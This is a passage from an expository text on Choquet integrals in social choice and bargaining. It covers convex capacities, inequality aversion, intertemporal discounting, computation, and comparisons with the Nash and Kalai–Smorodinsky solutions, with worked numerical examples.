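To get from the first statement to the second, take a vector x and the personal weights for its ordering. Each person's weight is the amount they add to v by joining the group of everyone better off. We first show that these weights lie in the core. Build up any group S from its best-off member to its worst-off. By convexity, each member's weight is at least the amount they add to v by joining only the better-off members of S. These amounts sum to v(S), so the total weight of S is at least v(S).

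The score of x is therefore the weighted sum given by one of the weight vectors in the core, and no other vector in the core gives a lower sum. This is because, if we cut x into layers, every weight vector in the core gives the group that reaches a layer at least as much weight as the capacity does, and both give the bottom layer a weight of 1.

The third statement follows because the sum of two vectors is scored with a single set of weights, whereas each vector scored separately gets the weights that are worst for it. Finally, to recover convexity, take the vector with ones for group A and zeros elsewhere, and the corresponding vector for group B. Their sum equals the sum of the vectors for "A or B" and "A and B". Those two vectors are comonotonic, so the score of the sum is v(A or B) + v(A and B). By the third statement, this is at least v(A) + v(B).

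In the three-person example, the core contains all weights that sum to 1 with persons 1 and 2 between 0.2 and 0.5 each and person 3 between 0.3 and 0.4. Its corners are the four sets of weights found earlier for the six orderings. For (6, 2, 4), they give 3.4, 3.6, 4.6 and 4.4, and the lowest is indeed the score. (Other sets of weights, which are not the core of any convex capacity, give min-over-weights rules that are not Choquet integrals.)

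Martin and Perny (2020), in *New Computational Models for the Choquet Integral*, use an example with two people and five feasible vectors to show how convexity affects choices. All three capacities in the example favour person 1, but only the first is additive.

| v(1), v(2) | (9, 1) | (7, 2) | (4, 3) | (2, 7) | (1, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.3, 0.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
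| 0.2, 0.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The best vector moves from (9, 1) to (7, 2) to (4, 3) as the capacity gets further from additive. No weighted sum could make either of the last two the best, because one of the extreme vectors always scores higher. Martin and Perny also report a result from portfolio theory that a Choquet integral never ranks an average of equally good vectors below the originals if and only if the capacity is convex. The carers' capacity is not convex, since it gives (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) a score of 0.8 each but their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1), only 0.65. More generally, convexity is incompatible with the view that ruining two people is worse than the sum of ruining each, because the convexity inequality for "everyone but person 1" and "everyone but person 2" rules it out.

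### Inequality between people with unequal weights

With Shapley values as personal weights, the integral equals a weighted average of utilities minus a penalty for each group S. The penalty is m(S) times the gap between the group's mean utility and its lowest. For (6, 2, 4), the weighted average is 4. Persons 1 and 2 have a mean of 4 and a minimum of 2, so their penalty as a pair is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The group of all three has the same mean and minimum, and its penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The integral is therefore 4 − 0.6 = 3.4. For (6, 4, 2), the pair's gap is 1, so the total penalty falls to 0.4.

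The formula also works when the Shapley values differ, and the penalties are still zero when everyone has the same utility. Convexity makes the rule averse to inequality in the sense that a person's weight never falls when more people move ahead of them. This compares each person only with themselves in other positions, so a unit of utility does not always count for more when it goes to the worse-off of two people. Person 1's weight rises from 0.2 when they are best off to 0.5 when they are worst off, while person 3's rises only from 0.3 to 0.4.

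A transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one can therefore lower the score. In (4, 2, 6), person 3, the best off, has a weight of 0.3, and person 1, in the middle, has a weight of 0.2. Moving half a unit from person 3 to person 1 gives (4.5, 2, 5.5), and the score falls from 3.6 to 3.55.

Ruling this out requires a stronger condition, antibuoyancy, under which weights never increase from the worst-off to the best-off person in any ordering. *Capacities satisfying the buoyancy property on average* (2025) links this condition to the principle that transfers to worse-off people are good. Antibuoyancy implies convexity. If persons i and j are adjacent in the ranking, the worse-off one must have at least as much weight as the other. Adding the inequalities for the two possible orders gives the convexity inequality.

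Among people whose entries mean the same thing, antibuoyancy seems the better account of inequality aversion, and a planner who rejects it should have to justify that to the middle person in (4, 2, 6). Among regions, it is too strong a requirement. If region 1 is best off and region 3 is next, their weights under the squared population shares are 0.25 and 0.24, so a one-for-one transfer of average utility from region 1 to region 3 lowers the score. But region 1 has two and a half times as many people, so one unit per head there equals two and a half units per head in region 3. The weights per inhabitant are still lower in better-off regions.

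### Dates in place of people

If the entries are rewards that one person receives at successive dates, symmetry has little appeal, because most people would rather have a reward sooner. The usual method multiplies the utility at each later date by a further constant factor. *About delay aversion* criticises this method because it cannot distinguish impatience, myopia and delay aversion. A capacity over sets of dates allows more varied attitudes.

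Alcantud (2025), in *A characterization of delay averse Choquet integrals for intertemporal analysis*, asks which Choquet integrals are strongly averse to delay when there are finitely many dates. Alcantud shows that a monotonic evaluation has this aversion if and only if it is consistent with cumulative domination. Roughly, this means that one stream of rewards must not be ranked below another if its running total is at least as high at every date. A Choquet integral meets this requirement if and only if its capacity satisfies a condition called "temporal anti-buoyancy".

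With two dates, moving a unit of reward from the second to the first never lowers the running total, so the first date must have at least as much weight as the second, whichever has the larger reward. This requires v(1) to be at least 1/2 and v(2) to be at most 1/2, whereas ordinary antibuoyancy requires both to be at most 1/2. With v(1) = 0.6 and v(2) = 0.3, the stream (10, 2) scores 6.8 and (11, 1) scores 7, so taking from the poorer date to give to the richer one is an improvement. The capacity is still convex, and the score equals 0.65x1 + 0.35x2 minus 0.05 times the gap. The person therefore prefers rewards that are both early and smooth, but cares more about getting them early.

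*The capacity compliance problem*, another 2025 paper by Alcantud, refines discounting with capacities in which dates interact only in pairs, as they do here. When the entries are dates, the person who loses later is the same one who gained earlier. The same capacity would be hard to defend if the entries were two people, because it would count any transfer from person 2 to person 1 as an improvement, however rich person 1 was.

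### Fewer numbers

The usual way to reduce the 2^n − 2 numbers that a general capacity needs is to set the Möbius weights of large groups to zero. A capacity is k-additive if k is the size of the largest group with a non-zero weight. An additive capacity has k = 1, and the three-person capacity has k = 3 because the group of all three people has a weight of 0.1. With k = 2, ten people have 10 personal weights and 45 pair weights that must add up to 1, which leaves 54 numbers to choose. Allowing non-zero weights for groups of three raises this to 174.

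When only pairs interact, the score is a weighted average minus the sum, over all pairs, of half of m(ij) times the utility gap between i and j. A planner for ten people then chooses ten average weights and decides how much each of the 45 gaps matters. Checking monotonicity for ten people generally takes 5,120 inequalities, one for each person and each group they might join. With pairs only, it is enough to check that no one's negative pair weights add up, in absolute value, to more than their personal weight.

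Miranda and colleagues give an axiom for this restriction. Suppose persons i and j are equally well off and each could receive a small gift. Take the gain from giving both gifts and subtract the gains from giving each gift alone. The axiom requires that this difference not depend on who else is better off than i and j, though it may depend on who i and j are. The three-person capacity violates this. For persons 1 and 2, the difference is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 per unit if person 3 is below them, and 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.3 per unit if person 3 is above them.

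Miranda and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the axiom. It compares differences between scores, so the planner has to say how much better one vector is than another, not just which is better. They also find the versions for larger k hard to state in ordinary language. The case for stopping at pairs is therefore mostly practical. Someone who thinks that being behind everybody is worse than being behind each person separately has a reason to go beyond pairs.

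### Learning the capacity from judgements

Timonin describes how analysts can infer the capacity from a planner's rankings of particular vectors, so the planner need not state its values directly. The integral is linear in the capacity, so each ranking gives a linear inequality. For example, if the planner prefers (6, 4, 2) to (6, 2, 4), then 2 + 2v(12) + 2v(1) > 2 + 2v(13) + 2v(1), so v(12) > v(13). Analysts can add inequalities for general statements, such as that one person's Shapley value should be at least another's. A computer can then check whether any capacity satisfies all the inequalities. If none does, it can search for a capacity that contradicts the fewest judgements.

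The more common problem is that many capacities fit. A few dozen answers cannot determine 1,022 numbers, and two capacities that both match every answer may give different results for the next decision. Timonin points out that this matters less for prediction than for interpretation, because conclusions about who is important, or which people belong together, may reflect the analyst's choice among capacities that fit equally well. This is a serious defect in a public decision, because people who get less are entitled to know whose judgement led to that result.

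### Finding the best vector

Once the capacity is known, the planner still has to find the feasible vector with the highest score. If no Möbius weight is negative and linear inequalities describe the feasible set, this is a linear programme, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. It has one extra variable z(S) for each group with a non-zero weight, which stands for the utility of the group's worst-off member. For the three-person capacity, we maximise

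0.2x1 + 0.2x2 + 0.3x3 + 0.2z(12) + 0.1z(123),

where z(12) is at most x1 and at most x2, and z(123) is at most each of the three utilities. Since the weights on z(12) and z(123) are positive, the programme raises each until it equals the lowest utility in its group. With a negative weight it would push the variable down without limit, and the method fails.

Some convex capacities have negative Möbius weights. If each person alone has a capacity of 0 and each pair has 0.4, the capacity is convex, but the group of three has a weight of −0.2. Martin and Perny's method covers all convex capacities, and relies on the score being the lowest weighted sum over the core. It starts with the weights for one ordering of the people and finds the vector with the highest weighted sum. It then sorts the people by their utility in that vector and calculates the vector's true score. If the true score is lower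 than the weighted sum, the method adds the weights for the new ordering and finds the vector whose lowest weighted sum, over the orderings listed so far, is highest. It repeats these steps until that lowest weighted sum equals the vector's true score.

With v(1) = 0.3 and v(2) = 0.2, the weights are (0.8, 0.2) when person 2 is ahead and (0.3, 0.7) when person 1 is. The search starts with (0.8, 0.2), under which the best of the five vectors above is (9, 1), with an expected score of 7.4. But person 1 is ahead in this vector, so its true score is 3.4. After the search adds (0.3, 0.7), the best vector is (7, 2). Its expected and true scores are both 3.5, so the search ends.

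Martin and Perny tested this on problems in which people jointly choose items within a budget and each item is worth a different amount to each person. An older programme with one variable for each group took an average of 395 seconds for 17 people and 1,000 items, and beyond 17 people it failed to solve some problems within two hours. The new method took 57 seconds for 500 people and 1,000 items. On average it needed to add only 24 of the more than 10^1,000 possible orderings of 500 people.

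The method also extends to planners who treat gains and losses differently. Such a planner might prefer (3, 9) to (5, 5) but (−5, −5) to (−7, −1). Subtracting 10 from everyone's utility turns the first choice into the second, so no Choquet integral can produce both preferences. Using one capacity for gains and another for losses can produce both, but the computation is much slower. It took an average of 785 seconds with 15 people and 500 items.

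Martin and Perny leave non-convex capacities, like the carers', to future research. *Capacities satisfying the buoyancy property on average* notes that antibuoyancy makes optimisation efficient. It proposes weaker conditions that hold only on average, along with linear constraints for imposing them when learning a capacity from data.

For large groups, choosing the capacity is now the harder problem. No computer could store a separate number for each of the 2^500 groups in the largest tests, so those capacities must have followed some compact formula. A planner for 500 people would also need a formula and would have to justify it to them.

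## Choquet rules in bargaining

With two people, a capacity is determined by two numbers, v(1) = a and v(2) = b, so we can follow everything a Choquet rule does. Suppose the two can agree on any gains that satisfy x1 + 2x2 ≤ 12, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Person 1 can gain two units for each unit that person 2 gives up. The extreme agreements are (12, 0) and (0, 6), and the best equal one is (4, 4). The Choquet scores of these three agreements are 12a, 6b and 4, respectively.

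Equal gains, at (4, 4), score highest if a is below 1/3 and b is below 2/3. If person 2 gives up one unit from there, person 1 gains two. Person 2 is then behind, so the lost unit has a weight of 1 − a and each gained unit has a weight of a. The move raises the score only if 2a > 1 − a, so a must be above 1/3. In the other direction, person 2 gains one unit with a weight of b, and person 1 loses two units with a weight of 1 − b each. That move raises the score only if b > 2(1 − b), so b must be above 2/3.

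| a | b | (12, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 6) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 4 | 1.8 | (4, 4) |
| 1/3 | 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 1.8 | everything from (4, 4) to (12, 0) |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 4 | 1.8 | (12, 0) |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 4 | 4.8 | (0, 6) |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 4 | 5.4 | (0, 6) |

When a = 1/3, the score is (x1 + 2x2)/3 wherever person 1 is ahead, so all the boundary points in that region have the same score. For any other a, the score rises or falls steadily along this segment, because the boundary is straight and the weights stay the same. The point (6, 3) is therefore never the only point with the highest score, although it looks like a sensible compromise and is the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the gains.

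The choice can also jump when the feasible set changes slightly. Suppose a and b are still 0.3 and the constraint is x1 + kx2 ≤ 12. At k = 2.3, the best equal agreement gives each person about 3.64 and so scores higher than (12, 0), which scores 3.6. At k = 2.4, the best equal agreement gives each person only about 3.53, so the rule selects (12, 0) and person 2 gets nothing. A small error in measuring k could easily lead an arbitrator to choose the wrong agreement.

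These jumps come from straight edges in the boundary of the feasible set. Suppose instead that two people divide 340 units of money, and person 1's utility is the square root of their money while person 2's is half the square root. The boundary is then the curve x1² + 4x2² = 340. The rule picks (12, 7), which scores 8.5, against about 8.25 for the best equal agreement. On this curve, small changes in a move the choice gradually. The rule still favors equality, because the weights switch there. With a = b = 0.3 and a convex feasible set, it chooses equal gains unless, starting from there, one person could gain more than 7/3 units for each unit the other loses.

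### From choices to a ranking

A social welfare function rationalises a bargaining solution if, in every problem, the solution picks exactly the feasible vectors that maximise the function. The Choquet integral rationalises a Choquet rule by definition. It is harder to tell from a solution's choices alone whether any function rationalises it.

The main condition is Arrow's choice axiom. If the feasible set shrinks and at least one chosen vector is still feasible, the solution must choose exactly the previously chosen vectors that remain. This extends Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives to solutions that can pick several vectors. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) adapts a theorem from *Revealed Group Preferences on Non-Convex Choice Problems* (Ok and Zhou, 1999). Under the adapted theorem, an efficient and continuous solution satisfies the axiom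 if and only if it picks the best vectors under some complete, transitive and continuous ranking in which more for everyone is better.

To recover the ranking, we consider the problem that contains only x, y and the vectors obtained from them by throwing utility away. We rank x at least as high as y if the solution picks x from this problem. This ranking is transitive. Suppose x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, and put all three in one problem. If the solution picks z, it also picks y, because y is among its choices when only y and z are available. Likewise, if it picks y, it also picks x. So it always picks x, and by the axiom it still picks x after we remove y, which means x is at least as good as z.

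A problem built from two vectors in this way is usually not convex, so the test needs a theory that covers situations without lotteries. Such situations also arise in practice. *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) cites a 1960 analysis of two firms with unequal marginal costs, whose feasible profits can form a non-convex set.

Continuity requires only that a limit of chosen vectors be chosen in the limiting problem. The jump between k = 2.3 and k = 2.4 is compatible with this because at k = 7/3, equal gains and (12, 0) both score 3.6, and the rule chooses both and every vector between them.

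Xu and Yoshihara say the ranking can be interpreted as the majority preferences of an arbitration committee, the preferences that the bargainers reveal as a group, or the judgement of a benevolent planner. The planner interpretation suits Choquet rules best, because majority preferences can be cyclic and two bargainers have no obvious reason to act as if they shared a capacity.

### Why the solution may pick several vectors

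Requiring a solution to pick exactly one vector can be very restrictive. Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* reports a theorem by Joseph Greenberg about two-person problems that may be non-convex. If a single-valued solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, treats the two people alike in symmetric problems, and never picks a vector when both could have more, it must always give them the largest equal gain.

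Suppose the feasible vectors are (12, 0), (0, 12), (4, 4) and any vector reached from these by throwing utility away. The problem is symmetric between the two people, so a symmetric solution that picks one vector has to pick (4, 4). If we remove (0, 12), then (4, 4) is still feasible and must remain the choice. Such a solution can therefore never pick (12, 0) when (4, 4) is available. A Choquet rule with a = b = 0.4 can, however, because it picks both (12, 0) and (0, 12) from the first problem, and (12, 0) from the second.

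Ok and Zhou's 1999 paper gives another reason to allow several vectors. No continuous single-valued solution is strongly efficient in every closed and bounded problem with free disposal. Strong efficiency means that nobody could have more without someone else having less. In the problem generated by (4, 1) and (1, 4), suppose person 2's gain in the second vector falls gradually from 4 to 1. At the end, only (4, 1) is strongly efficient. Since the choice cannot jump from one vector to the other, it must have been (4, 1) from the start. But if person 1's gain in the first vector falls from 4 to 1 instead, the same reasoning shows that the original choice must have been (1, 4), which is a contradiction.

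When a solution picks several vectors, the group still has to choose one of them. If a = 1/3, the rule ranks (12, 0) and (4, 4) equally, but the first person prefers (12, 0) and the second prefers (4, 4). They need a further procedure, such as a coin toss, and the capacity does not determine which procedure is fair.

Nakada and Nakamura also object to how Arrow's axiom treats ties. Suppose an arbitrator picks both an equal outcome and an unequal one with a larger total, because neither seems clearly better. Then a slightly better equal outcome becomes feasible. It seems reasonable to replace the old equal outcome and keep the unequal one, but the axiom forbids this because it requires keeping either all of the old choices or none of them. With a = 1/3, adding (4.1, 4.1) to the two-person problem eliminates both (4, 4) and (12, 0). Choquet rules treat two vectors with the same score as equally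 good, so a tie cannot represent doubt about how they compare.

### Adding fixed amounts to everyone's gains

Maximising the sum of square roots also satisfies Arrow's axiom, efficiency and continuity, so these three conditions are not enough to characterise the Choquet rules. The Choquet rules differ from the square-root rule in how they respond when fixed amounts are added to people's gains.

With a = b = 0.3, the agreements (12, 0), (10, 1), (8, 2) and (4, 4) score 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 and 4. Adding (5, 1) to each gives (17, 1), (15, 2), (13, 3) and (9, 5), which score 5.8, 5.9, 6 and 6.2. Every score rises by 2.2, the score of (5, 1), so the ranking stays the same and the choice moves from (4, 4) to (9, 5).

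This always happens when the feasible vectors and the added vector t all rank people in the same order. By comonotonic additivity, C(x + t) = C(x) + C(t) for every feasible x. All scores rise by the same amount, the best vectors remain the best, and the choice moves by exactly t. (Throwing utility away can change the order of the people, but it never produces a higher score, so we can ignore the vectors that result.)

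If t favours the other person, the choice may not shift by exactly t. For example, the rule picks (4, 4) from the whole set x1 + 2x2 ≤ 12. If (0, 4) is added to every vector, an exact shift would give (4, 8), which scores 5.2. But (20/3, 20/3) is now feasible and scores about 6.7, so the rule picks that instead. Person 1 therefore gets more than before, and person 2 gains less than the 4 that was added.

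The order of the two people's utilities within the original set also matters. Adding (5, 1) to every point in the original set moves the choice to (19/3, 19/3), which scores about 6.3, rather than to (9, 5), which scores 6.2. This happens because the original set includes (4/3, 16/3), where person 2's four-unit lead exactly offsets person 1's four-unit lead in (5, 1).

Suppose the four extra units for person 2 are a subsidy that a government pays only if the two people reach an agreement. Person 1 can then argue that the subsidy is part of what they are dividing, because it depends on person 1's consent. If the government pays it regardless, the disagreement point becomes (0, 4). The possible gains are the same as before, so the rule picks gains of (4, 4) and person 2 ends up with 8. A planner who applied the same capacity to total utilities would pick (20/3, 20/3) in both cases. Such a planner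 lets person 2's secure income offset a smaller gain from the agreement, whereas a bargaining rule does not count that income.

When applied to problems built from just two vectors, the property for vectors in the same order becomes comonotonic independence, the main condition in the ranking theorem. Arrow's axiom, efficiency and continuity give the theorem's other conditions, so the solution must be a Choquet rule for some capacity. If the choice had to move by t for every shift, whatever the order, only weighted sums would remain by the same argument.

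### Linear and restricted invariance

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1994), in *Generalized Ginis and Cooperative Bargaining Solutions*, introduced the bargaining solutions that rank agreements by a generalised Gini of people's gains. For three or more people, they characterised these solutions by linear invariance and "some standard conditions". For two people, a weaker form of linear invariance is enough.

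Later papers treat conditions such as efficiency, anonymity and continuity as standard, along with Arrow's axiom if the aim is a fixed ranking. Generalised Gini solutions satisfy all of these, but so does maximising the sum of the square roots of utilities. Singling out rank weights therefore depends mainly on linear invariance.

The two-person case might need fewer assumptions because of its geometry. Suppose a ranking stays the same when everyone's gains rise by the same amount or are multiplied by the same positive number. If person 1 is ahead, any vector (x1, x2) consists of x2 for both people plus x1 − x2 for person 1 alone, so its score must be x2 + a(x1 − x2), where a is the score of (1, 0). The same reasoning applies when person 2 is ahead, with b, the score of (0, 1), in place of a. Any two-person rule with these two invariances is therefore a Choquet rule. With three people, the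 invariances also allow other rules, such as the mean minus half the standard deviation. For two people, that rule is the Choquet integral with a = b = 1/4.

Ok and Zhou then characterised all the Choquet bargaining solutions, including those that assign different weights to different people. Their counterpart to linear invariance is restricted invariance. Hinojosa, Mármol and Zarzuelo (2008), in *Inequality averse multi-utilitarian bargaining solutions*, later weakened both axioms to obtain a larger family that contains the generalised Gini solutions and the inequality-averse Choquet solutions.

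Given these results, a defender of a Choquet rule has to argue that a subsidy that keeps everyone's rank the same should leave the rest of the agreement unchanged. Negotiators can judge this condition even though scoring outcomes by a capacity may look arbitrary to them and they may have no opinion about what number a pair of people should get. Someone who rejects the condition, perhaps because they think a growing gap should count for more and more, has a reason to reject the whole family of Choquet rules.

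### When people leave with their share

According to the consistency principle, if someone takes their agreed gain and leaves the negotiation, the others should have no reason to change their part of the agreement. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996), in *Consistency, replication invariance, and generalized gini bargaining solutions*, use versions of this principle, together with axioms for a fixed population, to characterise the single-series Gini solutions and some of their subclasses. Single-series solutions take their weights from one sequence that starts with the best-off person.

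The Gini rule, with its sequence 1, 3, 5 and so on, shows why they need more than one version. Suppose person 1 gets 20 in any case, and persons 2 and 3 can get either (4, 4) or (3, 6). The weights for three people, from worst-off to best-off, are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. The vector (20, 3, 6) scores 53/9 and (20, 4, 4) scores 52/9, so the rule picks the first. If person 1 then leaves with 20, the weights for the other two become 3/4 and 1/4. The vector (4, 4) now scores 4 and (3, 6) scores 3.75, so the two would want to renegotiate.

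If person 1 gets 1 instead of 20, the rule prefers (1, 4, 4) to (1, 3, 6), by 21/9 to 20/9, and still prefers (4, 4) to (3, 6) after person 1 leaves. Removing the person who gains least never changes the others' relative weights, but removing anyone else can.

Only equal weights pass the test no matter who leaves. If the middle person of three leaves, the weight on the worst-off changes from the third entry of the sequence to the second, so these two entries must be equal. If the best-off person leaves, the ratio of the third entry to the second must equal the ratio of the second to the first. Together, these conditions make all three entries equal. This is consistent with the 1996 paper, which includes the utilitarian solution among its subclasses. A group that expects members to settle and leave at different times therefore has a practical reason to rank outcomes by the sum of gains, unless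 it can make the agreement binding on those who remain.

Blackorby and colleagues add replication invariance to single out the single-parameter Gini solutions, for which f(p) is a power of p. In bargaining, replication invariance means that if identical groups negotiate together, each group should get what it would have got alone. The weight sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 violates this. For two people, the rule puts weight 2/3 on the lower gain and 1/3 on the higher, so it ranks (3, 6.5) above (4, 4), by about 4.17 to 4. If two such pairs negotiate together, the weights become 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and the rule ranks equal gains of 4 for all four people above two copies of (3, 6.5), by 4 to 3.7.

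### When alternatives disappear

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is one of the most disputed axioms in bargaining theory. In the two-person problem with a = b = 0.3, suppose a new law caps person 1's gain at 4. The agreement (4, 4) is still feasible, so the axiom requires the rule to pick it again. Every agreement that the law removes was better for person 1 and worse for person 2 than (4, 4). Person 1's highest possible gain has fallen from 12 to 4, so (4, 4) now gives person 1 the whole maximum instead of a third of it, while person 2's highest possible gain is still 6.

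Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, recalls that Nash expressed misgivings about the axiom in 1953 and that Luce and Raiffa criticised it in 1957 for covering changes biased against particular people. Nakada and Nakamura quote Thomson's question about such a person: "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?"

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, says this controversy motivated the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum possible gain. In the example, adding the cap moves this solution from (6, 3) to (3, 4.5).

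An arbitrator can reply that the law changes neither what (4, 4) gives the two people nor how good that is. If (4, 4) was better than all the other agreements, it is still better than those that remain. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, agrees that the criticism loses its validity when the social welfare function comes from outside the bargaining problem.

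The reply works for an arbitrator who already has a capacity and a reason for it. It does not help someone who wants to use the axiom to show that there should be a fixed ranking, because it assumes one. Mariotti also finds it hard to see the axiom as a compelling requirement of fair arbitration, though it may be a sound criterion of individual rationality. The axiom's plausibility therefore depends on what the solution is for. Kıbrıs distinguishes solutions that describe how negotiations end from those that prescribe how they should end. The axiom is doubtful as a description if people bargain harder when their opponent has lost options, but it is much easier to defend as a prescription.

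One argument for a Choquet rule over the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not assume that the outcome should come from a ranking. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, person 1 gets 6 instead of 3 because agreements such as (12, 0) exist, even though (12, 0) gives person 2 no more than disagreement would. Person 1 therefore has a motive to look for extreme proposals that nobody intends to carry out. Such proposals don't affect the outcome under a Choquet rule unless they score well. The outcome still reflects the power that comes from being able to walk away, because the rule measures gains from the disagreement point.

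Xu and Yoshihara mention another defence, based on solidarity: when the feasible set changes, one person should not gain while another loses. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates this in the example, because person 1 loses three units under the cap while person 2 gains 1.5. But Choquet rules can violate solidarity much more severely when the old choice is no longer feasible. As k rises from 2.3 to 2.4, the feasible set shrinks, yet person 1's gain more than triples and person 2 loses everything. Someone who accepts independence of irrelevant alternatives because of solidarity should therefore hesitate to use a Choquet rule with a = b = 0.3.

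Nakamura's compromise applies the axiom only when everyone's highest possible gain is the same before and after the change, so it does not apply to the cap. This restricted axiom and standard conditions, including invariance to each person's unit of utility, lead to rules that first divide each person's gain by that person's maximum. A symmetric Choquet integral can then score the resulting fractions. With a = b = 0.3, this method picks (6, 3) before the cap and (4, 4) after it, so person 2 does benefit from person 1's lost options. But the method ranks (4, 3) above (3, 4) before the cap and (3, 4) above (4, 3) after it, so the arbitrator can no longer justify a choice by saying that one agreement is simply better than another.

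## Whether utilities can be compared: the dispute with the Nash solution

In the two-person problem x1 + 2x2 ≤ 12, Ann and Bob divide six units of capital. Ann gets 2 units of utility from each unit and Bob gets 1. With v(1) = v(2) = 0.3, the Choquet rule picks (4, 4), so Ann gets two units of capital and Bob gets four. The Nash solution picks (6, 3), which splits the capital evenly.

Suppose we measure Bob's utility in units half as large, so that all his numbers double. The constraint becomes x1 + x2 ≤ 12, and the Choquet rule picks (6, 6). In the old units this is (6, 3), so Bob loses a unit of capital only because we changed his units. The Nash solution gives (6, 3) in the old units before and after the change. Whether this counts against the Choquet rule depends on whether the size of Bob's units meant anything.

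### What each rule needs to compare

D'Aspremont and Gevers classify rules by which changes to the utility numbers leave the ranking of vectors unchanged. The more such changes a rule allows, the less its user has to know about how different people's utilities compare.

A Choquet integral ranks utility vectors the same way after any common change of unit and zero point. If we replace every utility xi with p + q·xi, where q is positive, people stay in the same order and keep their weights. Since the weights sum to 1, each vector's score changes from C(x) to p + q·C(x), which preserves the ranking.

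Shifting the zero point of one person's utilities can reverse a Choquet ranking. If each person alone has a weight of 0.3, (4, 4) scores 4 and (12, 0) scores 3.6. Adding 10 to all of person 2's utilities gives (4, 14) and (12, 10), which score 7 and 10.6. The same shift doesn't change a weighted-sum ranking, because every option's total rises by the same amount. A weighted sum therefore requires comparable units but not comparable levels. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove the converse, that a continuous ranking must be a weighted sum if separate shifts in zero points never change it and it counts a gain for everyone as an improvement. A Choquet ranking is therefore unaffected by such shifts only if its capacity is additive.

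Maximin requires utility levels to be comparable across people, but not utility units. If no utilities are negative, squaring them all leaves the same person worst off and preserves the order of any two minimums. Under most Choquet rules, squaring can change the ranking. If v(S) = 0.3, for example, giving 1 to each member of S and 0 to everyone else is exactly as good as giving everyone 0.3. Squaring doesn't change the first vector but turns the second into 0.09 for everyone, which breaks the tie. Only capacities whose values are all 0 or 1, such as maximin's, avoid this problem.

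The table shows which changes leave each ranking intact when all utilities are positive. The last column is for the ranking by the product of utilities, which the Nash solution uses.

| Change to the numbers | Equal-weight sum | Maximin | Choquet, v(1) = v(2) = 0.3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply everyone's by the same factor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add the same amount to everyone's | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
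| Add a different amount to each person's | Yes | No | No | No |
| Multiply each person's by a different factor | No | No | No | Yes |
| Apply one increasing function to everyone's | No | Yes | No | No |

The zero point is less of a problem in bargaining, because adding 10 to all of Bob's utilities also raises his utility from disagreement by 10 and leaves his gains the same. A rule that scores gains therefore needs only comparable units. A planner who applies the same capacity to people's total well-being also needs to know who is better off than whom.

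The shared zero matters to the Nash solution too. D'Aspremont and Gevers derive a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem for rankings that stay the same when each person's utility unit and zero point are changed separately. If such a ranking also respects unanimous preferences and compares any two options without regard to the others, it must follow one person's strict preferences. The Nash solution avoids this result because it uses disagreement as a common starting point.

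### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

As Kıbrıs explains, the Nash solution, which maximises the product of people's gains, is the only single-valued solution for convex problems that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Scale invariance means that if one person's utilities are multiplied by a positive number, that person's utility in the chosen vector is multiplied by the same number and everyone else's stays the same.

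To prove this for Ann and Bob, we measure her gains in units of 6 and his in units of 3, so the constraint becomes y1 + y2 ≤ 2. This problem is symmetric, so an efficient, symmetric solution picks (1, 1), which is (6, 3) in the original units. For any other two-person problem, we choose units that put the Nash solution at (1, 1). Because the feasible set is convex and the product of gains is largest there, the set lies inside the triangle y1 + y2 ≤ 2. An efficient, symmetric solution picks (1, 1) from the triangle and, by independence, from the smaller set.

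The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives everyone the largest possible equal fraction of their best gain, also picks (6, 3), half of Ann's best gain of 12 and half of Bob's 6. The one-step proof didn't use independence, so every single-valued solution that is efficient, symmetric and scale invariant picks (6, 3) here. Someone who prefers (4, 4) has to reject scale invariance, whatever they think of independence.

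The two solutions can differ when the boundary is curved. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union negotiates with a candidate country over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, and both solutions set the tariff at 1/2. If the candidate is more risk-averse, with payoff √t, the Nash solution lowers the tariff to 1/3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.38. This is plausible as a prediction, since a country that fears a breakdown in talks may settle for less, but it is harder to see why a fair arbitrator should give the candidate less because of that fear.

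### The case for scale invariance

In bargaining theory, utility numbers usually represent preferences over lotteries. If Bob is indifferent between a sure agreement and a lottery with equal chances of his best agreement and no agreement, the sure agreement gives him half the utility gain of his best one. This fixes the ratios between his gains but not their size. Doubling his utility numbers leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, so an arbitrator who knows only those preferences has no reason to move any capital in response.

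The next table shows how much the unit can matter. It lists each rule's result after Bob's utilities are multiplied by different factors, with the results converted back to the original units.

| Bob's utilities multiplied by | Equal-weight sum | Maximin | Choquet, v(1) = v(2) = 0.3 | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (12, 0) | (3.4, 4.3) | (12, 0) | (6, 3) |
| 1 | (12, 0) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (6, 3) |
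| 2 | all efficient agreements | (6, 3) | (6, 3) | (6, 3) |
| 4 | (0, 6) | (8, 2) | (8, 2) | (6, 3) |
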